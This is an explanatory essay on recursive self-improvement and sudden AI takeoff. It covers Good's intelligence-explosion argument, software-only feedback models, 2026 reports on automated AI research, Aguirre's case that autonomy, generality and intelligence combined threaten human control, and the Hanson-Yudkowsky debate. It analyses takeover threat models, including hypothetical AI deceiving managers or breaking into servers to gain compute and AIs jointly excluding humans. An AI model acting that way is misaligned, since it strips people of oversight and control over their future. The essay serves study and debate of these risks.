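# Recursive self-improvement and sudden AI takeoff: could it displace humanity, and does combining capabilities raise the risk?

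## What a self-improvement loop is, and what a sudden takeoff would be

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones, with or without humans taking part. Some researchers think this process could squeeze years of progress into months, and that humans could permanently lose control of their future to the resulting AI. Others expect it to resemble the rest of the history of technology, in which good tools help to make better tools without a sudden acceleration. People also disagree about whether the danger depends on how many different abilities developers put into one system.

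The idea goes back to the 1960s and was speculation for most of the time since. It is now a practical question because the companies that build the most capable models are trying to automate their own research, and have made some progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with most of the speed-up. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to take seriously the chance that AI will do all AI research within a few years.

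### How a frontier model gets built

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, which are set through training. Software runs huge amounts of data through the model, measures the errors in its output and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Developers then train it further, for instance by having it attempt mathematics and programming problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. All of this takes compute, the computing power for training models, running them and testing ideas. A big training run can last three months or more.

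Most of the research behind a frontier model happens before its large training run. Suppose someone at an AI company suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw the easy material first. A colleague writes code to sort the training data by difficulty. The team trains a few small models with the sorting and a few without, watches for crashes, and compares the results. If the gain holds up as the test models get larger, the team uses the change in training the next frontier model. They then evaluate what that model can do and how it misbehaves, and use the results to come up with new ideas to test.

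*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI can help with every one of these steps, though not equally well. AI systems can help choose between ideas by predicting which of two proposals will score better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), sometimes more accurately than human experts. Designing an experiment mostly involves writing code and collecting data. Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs by themselves, have improved greatly, and models also generate artificial data for training other models. AI could help monitor training runs and diagnose failures, but there is little data on how well it does so. It already helps analyse results by drawing charts and finding patterns across many runs. OpenAI also reports using agents to train and evaluate its future models.

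Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sorts the same work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). In mid-2026 Claude could match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a specified experiment, but was well behind them at choosing goals. In the example above, the parts that depended most on humans were the hunch about easy material and the decision to use compute on it.

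The loop can improve both hardware and software. Hardware improvements give developers more and better chips, while software improvements get more out of the chips they have. A common measure of software improvement is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that, on one simple measure, the training required to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Software matters most to the fear of a runaway because a better model can start work on its successor almost at once, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured. The time one full turn of the loop takes is called its generation time.

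### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wanted such a machine built. He opens the essay by claiming that human survival depends on building it early, and he adds the proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

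Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because machines can keep designing better machines without progress speeding up. If the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before, every machine is better than its designer, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 120. If each machine instead takes a year to design a successor that scores ten points higher, progress continues forever at the same rate. Progress speeds up only if the gains get bigger or the turns of the loop get shorter.

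Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea of an intelligence explosion, accepts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the main issue is how much additional ability to improve each improvement brings. Good's argument needs what the philosopher David Chalmers had already called the "proportionality thesis", that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee this. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress as the easy discoveries ran out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accordingly places the threshold for a runaway at the point where an improvement adds enough research productivity to outweigh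 the growing difficulty of the next one. That point need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence, so even a brilliant machine could be below it if its field had few discoveries left.

How fast a self-improvement loop runs is separate from how much it gains in each round. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. In that reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. A small fraction of the neutrons came out late, so the reaction doubled only every two minutes, and the team had plenty of time to watch it grow and then shut it down. With the same multiplication per neutron but no reliance on the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an intelligence explosion in which people can still intervene might differ from one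 in which they can't more in how long each round of improvement takes than in how much each round gains.

### Four claims that often travel together

Arguments about self-improving AI tend to slide from one of these to the next:

1. AI helps to build AI.
2. AI does all of the work of building its successor.
3. Progress then keeps speeding up by itself.
4. Humanity is no longer in control of its future, and can't get control back.

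AI already helps to build AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained self-improvement loop. Computer chips have long powered the tools for designing better chips, and something similar is arguably true of most technologies.

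Having AI do all of the work would speed it up much more than having AI do most of it, because the parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, when Claude began producing far more code and human review became the bottleneck.

If AI research were fully automated, with no human reviewers left, progress might or might not accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues disagree with authors, such as Good, who treat full automation as sufficient, because the loop can still weaken if ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short. Full automation isn't necessary either, since AI might make a fixed number of human researchers so productive that progress keeps accelerating.

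The claim that humans would lose control of AI concerns the world outside the laboratory and needs its own argument. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that losing control of highly capable AI could, at the extreme, lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They also give reasons why an explosion might have less severe effects. AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics long before it does in every area. Experiments and supply chains would still slow new technologies, and safety research might also speed up.

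Someone can therefore accept the first half of the list and reject the second. For example, an engineer might expect AI to do all of the research at the leading companies by 2028, but also think that the automated researchers will quickly use up the easy improvements and that promising ideas will all have to wait for the same stock of chips. The engineer then expects full automation without acceleration, with new models appearing about as often as they do today, each somewhat better than the last. Rejecting acceleration doesn't rule out displacement, because people could also hand over control gradually, over decades, without an explosion. The engineer doubts displacement for a further reason, which is that an ordinary pace leaves time to notice what is going wrong and fix it.

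### The same words for different things

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in several ways, often inconsistently, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and on that basis wrote in 2026 that the world was "not there yet". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out, so by this definition it has already begun. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's original sense required a system to increase its capacity to improve, so merely getting better at some task would not count.

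Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the word as purely structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. The loop can extend beyond one program rewriting its own code to a whole organisation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres.

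"Intelligence explosion" is used even less consistently. For Chan, Winter and colleagues, it means that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as exponential growth in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster and better than before. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. That describes a mathematical model, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. A tenfold acceleration that then levelled off could be an explosion under the first definition but would not be one under the third. The following definitions distinguish these claims.

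| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones, with or without humans taking part |
| Full automation of AI research | The point at which AI can do all the work of building its successor without human researchers |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress that keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more people or computing power |
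| Intelligence explosion | Years of AI progress compressed into months or less by the feedback loop |
| Sudden takeoff | An intelligence explosion too fast for people and institutions to respond while it happens |
| Singular growth | Growth that, in a mathematical model, reaches infinity at a finite date |
| Displacement of humanity | Humans permanently losing control of their future to AI, whether by marginalisation or extinction |
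| Elasticity | The percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent |
| Narrow and broad capabilities | Skills that feed back into AI research, as against skills that matter in the rest of the world |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A scale by the research group Epoch AI that merges many benchmarks into one score |

### Bundling, and the main views

The second half of the question is about bundling, which means combining several capabilities, such as research skill, breadth and independent action, in one system. Those who worry about bundling think the combination is much more dangerous than the same abilities kept in separate tools. Ord's examples of AI contributing to AI research include a narrow system that designed a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation that makes up much of the arithmetic in training. That system takes part in the loop but can't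 do anything else. A bundled system would be an agent that can carry out AI research, understands biology, finance and computer security, and pursues long projects without supervision.

*AI Researchers' Views* reports disagreement over whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all. In the wider debate, some think the loop could become self-sustaining soon after AI takes over the research, then accelerate out of control within months. Some think the greatest danger comes from combining capabilities, and that developers could avoid much of it by keeping them separate. Others expect the loop to run through many AI systems, companies and people, rather than through one system improving itself in isolation. Still others think a sudden takeoff is very unlikely any time soon, however much of the code AI writes.

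## The case that self-improvement could run away

People who expect a runaway usually start from the small number of researchers who work on frontier AI, which Chan, Winter and colleagues put in the thousands. A company that wants more of them has to compete for people who spent years learning the job. If an AI system could do that job, the company could add a researcher whenever it had chips free to run another copy. Some copies would then work on making the next model more capable and reducing the computing power it needs, so the workforce could grow even if the company never bought another chip.

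### The copied workforce

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the company can use the same chips to run many copies at once. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated that the compute used to train a frontier model at the time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

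Unlike people, copies can also work day and night, and they all get better at once when developers improve the underlying model. As 梦瑶 (2026) points out in *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文*, nobody has to retrain millions of employees.

Better AI increases this workforce's capacity because each copy gets more done and needs less compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the number of copies as AK/c, where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for running copies, and c is the compute one copy needs at the outset. Doubling A therefore doubles the number of copies the same chips can run.

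This example uses invented round numbers. A company employs 2,000 researchers and has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model that can do their job. The copies work around the clock, about four times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week, so they work as many hours as 400,000 people. But they spend many of those hours on dead ends, and need ten times as many hours as a human to get the same result. They are therefore equivalent to 40,000 researchers, or twenty times the human staff. The copies then find a way to run the model on half the compute, which doubles the number of copies. They also train a successor that needs only five times as many hours as a human, which doubles what each copy gets done. The company now has the equivalent of 160,000 researchers on the same chips.

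Eighty times as many researchers would do research less than eighty times as fast, because they would duplicate each other's work and queue for chips to test their ideas on. Suppose every tenfold increase in the workforce only triples the pace. The 40,000 would then make progress about four times as fast as the original 2,000, and the 160,000 about eight times as fast. So even if crowding reduced the gains this much, the speed-up would still be large.

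Published estimates of the workforce vary widely. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), an essay from the American think tank FAI, each leading company's effective workforce grows within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect one company to have the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level, according to Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026). In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated perhaps 100 million, assuming that there would be tens of millions of AI chips by 2027 and that a human thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute.

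These figures differ partly because they describe different stages of automation and partly because nobody knows how much compute an expert-level AI researcher would need. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such system might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the compute needed to fall soon afterwards, as it has for earlier models, so they think a high initial requirement would only delay a takeoff.

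### Why software alone might be enough

Eth and Davidson ask whether better software alone could make AI progress speed up once AI research is fully automated. They assume the stock of chips stays fixed from that point, which addresses a common objection to an intelligence explosion, that chips take a long time to design and manufacture. Software here means everything except the chips, including the model's design, the training methods, the data, and the programs that let a model use tools or work with other models.

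They explain the answer with a toy model that measures research in papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the compute an AI researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. The next halving takes more papers, because the easy ideas are gone, but two researchers are now writing them. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

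| Papers needed for each doubling of the workforce | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as many as the last (2, 6, 18) | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | Progress slows down |
| Twice as many as the last (2, 4, 8) | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | Progress stays steady |
| One and a half times as many as the last (2, 3, 4.5) | 2 months | 1.5 months | About 1.1 months | Progress speeds up |

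Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime. In the bottom row, the waiting times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson don't expect this singular growth to happen literally, since physical limits would eventually slow progress.

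They think real AI research resembles the bottom row mainly because they estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, which probably outpaced the growth in the research effort behind it. Efficiency also leaves out much of the progress, because it doesn't count tasks that earlier models couldn't do at all. Different kinds of improvement also multiply. If a better training method doubles a model's usefulness and better tools double it again, the model becomes four times as useful.

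Self-improvement could stop if the first fully automated researchers were already close to the best that software can do on a given set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. The first automated researchers will also probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

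The argument is weakest where it relies on past software progress, which happened while compute was growing fast. More chips let researchers run more and bigger experiments, and may have let them find algorithms that only work at scales nobody had tried. If the supply of chips stopped growing, those discoveries might stop too. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their estimate to a range that includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

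They also suggest ways around the problem. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Small experiments can stand in for large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A huge workforce could also check every experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. These workarounds are plausible, but they are guesses about what automated researchers could do, and no one has tested them by holding a leading company's supply of chips fixed.

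Training time is another obstacle, because a model can't start work on its successor until its own training is finished. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Suppose a training run takes two months and new methods make training thirty times more efficient. The developer could use a tenfold gain to train a more powerful model and the remaining threefold gain to shorten the run to about three weeks. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, the delays shrink as the other steps in development get faster.

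They conclude that a software-only explosion is "at least decently likely", and that nobody can be confident either way. They add that even a feedback loop that slows down could be disruptive. If software first doubles in a month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, it still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. That is perhaps similar to a year of overall AI progress, including hardware, at the time they wrote, but it would start from systems that can already do all of AI research.

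### Three loops with different delays

The software feedback loop may still be too weak to drive runaway self-improvement on its own, but *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further loops that could add to it.

- **Software.** AI improves training methods, data and other software. The main delay is the roughly three months that it takes to train a new leading model, though improvements made after the main training run take much less time.
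- **Chip design.** AI takes over the research of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but at recent growth rates they would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist.
- **Chip production.** Robots build and run the factories, and mine and transport the raw materials. A new chip factory takes years to build.

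Davidson and colleagues expect automation to happen in that order. AI companies can watch their own staff and generate the data needed to automate their work. Much of the knowledge behind chips passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing it requires physical experiments. Production also needs advanced robots, and AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics.

The slower loops matter because they may be harder to exhaust. If robots can make everything that goes into more robots, then doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more. Improving the robots makes growth even faster, unless raw materials become too hard to extract. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of continued acceleration at about 50% for software alone and about 90% for all three loops together, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

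They also estimate how far each loop could go before it reached physical limits. Better software could be worth about ten trillion times as much compute, better chip designs a further factor of about a million, and more chip factories another factor of about 100,000 on Earth alone. If capabilities keep responding to compute as they have in recent years, the software gain would equal about four leaps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. These estimates are necessarily rough, because nobody has come close to the limits.

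If the software loop fizzles out, a sudden takeoff is much less likely, but an explosion is still possible. An explosion that needed only software could happen inside a single company's existing data centres, whereas one that depended on new chip factories would need years of construction in several countries, which governments could watch.

### The paper of September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues published the most prominent statement of the case on 28 September 2026. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The paper came out through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, and the authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan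 (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

Chan, Winter and colleagues' central claim is that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They make the workforce argument, and think the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate. As evidence that automation is under way, they cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete tasks that would take its staff days.

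The paper also contains a more specific projection, reported in DeepTech深科技's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026). If AI does all the research, if extra research effort keeps yielding as much progress as it has in three subfields of AI, and if no shortage of compute or data slows the work, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. What now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

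The paper hedges these claims heavily. It describes the evidence for a radical acceleration as "preliminary" and attributes the view that full automation could arrive within a few years to "some experts". It says there is no evidence yet that an explosion has begun, and that productivity gains so far haven't crossed the threshold for one. Olson lists factors that could prevent one, including limited compute, long training runs, diminishing returns and work that proves hard to automate.

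The signatories include people who direct frontier research and take the possibility seriously, so it is no longer a fringe concern. Their support doesn't make the conditions behind the tenfold figure more likely to hold. The figures on automation come from the companies themselves, and AI doing a growing share of the work doesn't by itself show that the loop sustains itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes opposite interpretations of the same developments. Some observers see the beginning of the loop that Good described, while others see something closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

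### From one program to a whole research process

Early writers on self-improvement, including Yudkowsky, often pictured a single program that could rewrite its own source code to become smarter. Frontier models can't easily improve this way, because nobody knows how to make one much smarter by directly editing the numbers set during training. A model can instead help design and train a successor.

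This makes the modern loop slower than the one originally imagined. A program that only had to edit its own text might improve overnight, whereas a new frontier model requires a training run. But the case for a runaway no longer depends on a program having a sudden insight about itself. Eth and Davidson assume only the ordinary kinds of software improvement that companies already make, found faster because many more researchers are looking for them.

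As of 2026, people can also support this case with the records of AI companies. In 2013, Yudkowsky had to reason from cases such as human evolution, because AI did almost none of the work of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace and asks what follows if the acceleration compounds. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. This depends on the acceleration compounding, since a one-off doubling would not imply superintelligence within a year.

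### What the case depends on

The argument for an explosion from software alone holds only if all of the following are true. Researchers can test most of them before AI research is fully automated.

1. AI can take over the parts of research that still depend on people, especially the choice of what to work on. If so, AI should carry a growing share of projects from the first idea to the final result without help, and the projects should get longer. If that share levels off while AI keeps getting better at coding, human judgement is still the bottleneck.

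2. Large numbers of copies can work usefully in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that methods of coordinating research have usually kept up with its growth in the past, but that they could become a much more serious limit if the workforce grows extremely quickly. A company could give ten times as many agents to the same problem, with the same chips for experiments, and see how much sooner they solve it.

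3. Each doubling of software quality takes less than twice as much research as the last. This requires good records of both research effort and software progress, and the result has to hold for frontier models as well as for the older and narrower fields that supply most of the data.

4. Software can keep improving without a growing supply of chips. Eth and Davidson suggest investigating whether past breakthroughs, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), depended on rapid growth in hardware. Research groups whose compute has stayed flat would provide another test.

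5. The turns of the loop get shorter. If companies keep spending their efficiency gains on bigger models that take just as long to train, the generation time will stay at several months however good the researchers are.

6. Each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did. Testing this takes repeated measurements inside the companies, by people who don't work for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one such measurement, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

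## The case that combining capabilities in one system raises the risk

The case for a runaway depends on a single ability, skill at AI research. A system that only improved training methods could drive the software loop, and people would still decide what to do with the resulting models. The worry about combining capabilities is that a system with other abilities as well could take that decision away from them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that people can manage AI that is highly autonomous, highly general or highly intelligent, but will lose control of AI that is all three. Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

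### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre defines autonomy as independence of action. A system has strong autonomy if it can complete tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight, as a self-driving car or a financial trading bot does. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle. A strongly general system can handle tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and learn new ones. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A specialised system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best, while a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks.

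A system can be strong in one property and weak in the others. Aguirre rated OpenAI's GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, is expert but narrow.

Without autonomy, even a brilliant general system is only an adviser. It could find the flaw in an experiment, write the code for the next one and explain what a supplier's contract allows, but it couldn't notice a week later that the new experiment had failed and start another by itself. Somebody has to read each answer and act on it, which slows the work down and gives that person a chance to refuse. An adviser can still contribute to recursive self-improvement if researchers carry out its suggestions. It could also give a criminal knowledge that used to require a team of specialists.

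Now suppose the system is expert and autonomous but narrow, like an agent that designs, tests and revises chip layouts all night. It might produce layouts that no engineer would have thought of. But it couldn't get more computing power by deceiving a manager or breaking into a server, because it has no information about managers or servers. Aguirre makes a similar point about chess programs, which can make moves that surprise everyone but only play chess.

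A system that is autonomous and general but not very intelligent is like a reliable, limited personal assistant. It can book a trip, fill in a tax form and sort a year of email. It can't do original research or outwit a competent security team, and when it makes a mistake, people can usually work out what happened. The main danger comes from using many such agents at once, which could run scams or flood public debate with fake people.

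Aguirre doesn't call any of these systems safe. He points out that a chainsaw isn't safe either, but it is a different kind of risk from a pet tiger. He would also put an expert virology system under stricter rules than its lack of breadth and autonomy would suggest. That exception is sensible. Counting properties is only a rough guide to danger, because one dangerous skill can matter more than a combination of harmless ones.

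### From the combination to loss of control

Each of the systems above depends on people for something it lacks. A system with all three properties wouldn't, so an employer could give it a whole job instead of part of one. In the chapter *At the threshold* of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes the combination as unique to humans so far. He thinks it is what many people have in mind when they talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether they hope for it or fear it.

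Aguirre expects competition to push people into handing over control to AI. The chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a chief executive whose rivals get faster and better decisions from AI advisers. The executive starts using them too, repeatedly finds the advice good, and ends up approving plans without understanding them. In another example, a company's staff work at a hundred times the speed of its chief executive, so they would get through nearly five months of work during one of the executive's working days.

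This is the best-supported part of the argument. The mechanism is clear, and milder versions already exist, as when programmers use AI because others who use it would undercut them. But people can reverse a decision to delegate as long as someone can take the job back, and Aguirre doesn't establish when that would stop being possible.

The argument for the next step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, is weaker. Aguirre says that AGI would by definition be better than people at designing improved versions of itself. But a better designer doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, and Good's argument has the same gap.

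Much of the argument depends on this step, because Aguirre concedes that autonomous AI at roughly human level might be manageable. Society already more or less manages a world full of intelligent people who act for themselves. On his account, then, combining the three properties isn't quite enough for control to fail unless the system also climbs well past human level. He calls that climb "not a law of nature" and thinks people could still prevent it if only a few parties controlled the technology and felt no pressure to race.

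Aguirre's claim that nobody could control a superintelligence rests largely on analogy. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. He says the impossibility "approaches a mathematical fact", but admits in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. The comparison also leaves out that people, unlike the fern, have some influence, because they choose how to train the systems that lead up to a superintelligence and what to give them access to.

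Aguirre also assumes, without showing, that the danger rises steeply when one system has all three properties. By late 2026, the leading models arguably met all three of his definitions, at least for work on a computer. They had expert-level skill in many fields, and at Anthropic they were already doing some of the research with only high-level supervision. Humanity did not lose control of its future as a result. Perhaps Aguirre's bar for a "strong" system is too low, and the danger starts with more capable systems. Or perhaps the risk grows gradually, so there is still reason for caution but no obvious place to stop.

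### Why the last missing skill can matter most

There is a better argument for a sudden jump in speed. Suppose a research project has five stages, each taking 100 days, and each has to finish before the next one starts. AI then learns to do the stages one by one, and completes each a hundred times faster.

| Stages that AI has made 100 times faster | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
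| None | 500 days | 1 |
| One | 401 days | 1.2 times |
| Two | 302 days | 1.7 times |
| Three | 203 days | 2.5 times |
| Four | 104 days | 4.8 times |
| All five | 5 days | 100 times |

Each new skill saves the same 99 days, but the last one speeds up research much more because so little other work remains. Under Amdahl's law, a company could automate most of its research and see only a moderate acceleration, then see a very large one when its AI gained the final skill. People who had watched the first four steps would have little reason to expect a much larger speedup from the fifth.

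The example assumes that AI can speed up the last stage as much as the others. If that stage became only ten times faster, the project would take 14 days, and the overall speed-up would be about 36 times. If the last stage were a 100-day training run, shortening it a hundredfold would require better training methods or more chips. The example also assumes that researchers can't reorganise the project to need less of the slow stage, and that faster work is just as good.

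Five separate tools would give the same speed-up as one system with all five skills if work passed between them instantly. But if a person had to check each tool's output and prepare it for the next, and each of the four handovers took five days, the project would take 25 days instead of five. The speed-up would fall from 100 times to 20.

Combining the skills in one system would remove the handovers between separate tools, which is a commercial reason to do it. But a person could use those handovers to notice that something was wrong. Keeping the tools separate would be safer but slower, and the relative delay would grow as the tools got faster. If a project has five stages of 100 days each, a total of 20 days of checking adds 4% to its length. If each stage takes one day, the same checking makes the project five times as long.

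### UberTool and the closed circle

The debate over whether a system with a complete set of abilities could outpace everyone else predates today's AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it, mostly in late 2008. "Foom" is slang for extremely fast self-improvement.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool. Many tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, where A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another unusually fast. It keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

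Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. In *Friendly Teams*, one of the 2008 posts, Hanson asked whether this wasn't an ideal starting point for an UberTool. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

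Hanson had made a broader version of this objection in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). He listed a "local singularity", meaning a runaway in one place, among several visions in which some part of the economy hardly depends on the rest of the world. He argued that the worldwide division of labour made people rich and that they probably won't give it up for a long time. A company that closes itself off may keep its own discoveries, but it loses access to much of what others discover and trade.

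Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's team could never have pulled ahead of the world, but gave different reasons. One was that the tools didn't improve the hardest part of the work. Word processing made typing easier, but it didn't help anyone think of a better argument. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing was spent on typing, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%.

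Yudkowsky's other reason was that Engelbart's team relied on the outside world for most of its progress. If a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its researchers 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. The gain would be 25% if the company created half of the progress it uses, and 45% if it created 90%. Yudkowsky concluded that a local runaway has to "swallow" as many of the processes that drive it as possible. Software tools in Engelbart's day couldn't do that, but a machine that could do the thinking itself might.

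This is a good argument for combining capabilities, but it doesn't imply that the combination would arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that a machine might make 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. If several countries were racing to build self-copying machines, each would get there in stages, and its rivals might keep up. But he thought such races would become less stable as each country depended less on the others, because a small lead could grow before anyone had time to react.

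Yudkowsky also expected one system to have many abilities, because he thought no one could build a human-like skill in isolation. An AI that could do biology research as a human does would need general abilities, such as forming new hypotheses and planning over long periods, which would let it learn other jobs too. He compared a system with just one such skill to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. His prediction looks fairly good for open-ended research, since the companies now automating their research use general models such as Claude. The prediction doesn't rule out narrow systems that solve well-defined problems, and whether skill at AI research brings other skills with it is a separate empirical question.

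Another of Yudkowsky's predictions now looks less accurate. He expected it to be very hard to transfer what one AI had learned to another with a different design, so each system's improvements would stay within that system. But developers now "distil" large models into smaller, more specialised ones by using the large model to produce training material for the small one. Aguirre notes that the cost of running big models already encourages this. Yudkowsky did allow for easier transfer between AIs with the same design, such as the many copies that one company can run.

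Towards the end of the debate, Hanson said the main disagreement was whether growth would be local. If AIs mostly improve by accumulating knowledge that their developers share, the whole industry could grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a long series of deep insights into AI design. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that much less growth might be needed, and that even a takeoff lasting two years would support his conclusion. Hanson replied that two years might give the world time to notice the system and destroy it.

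Yudkowsky then argued that even if no AI gets far ahead of the other AIs, all of them together could get far ahead of humans and might find it easy to agree to exclude humans. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that getting rid of humans would endanger those institutions.

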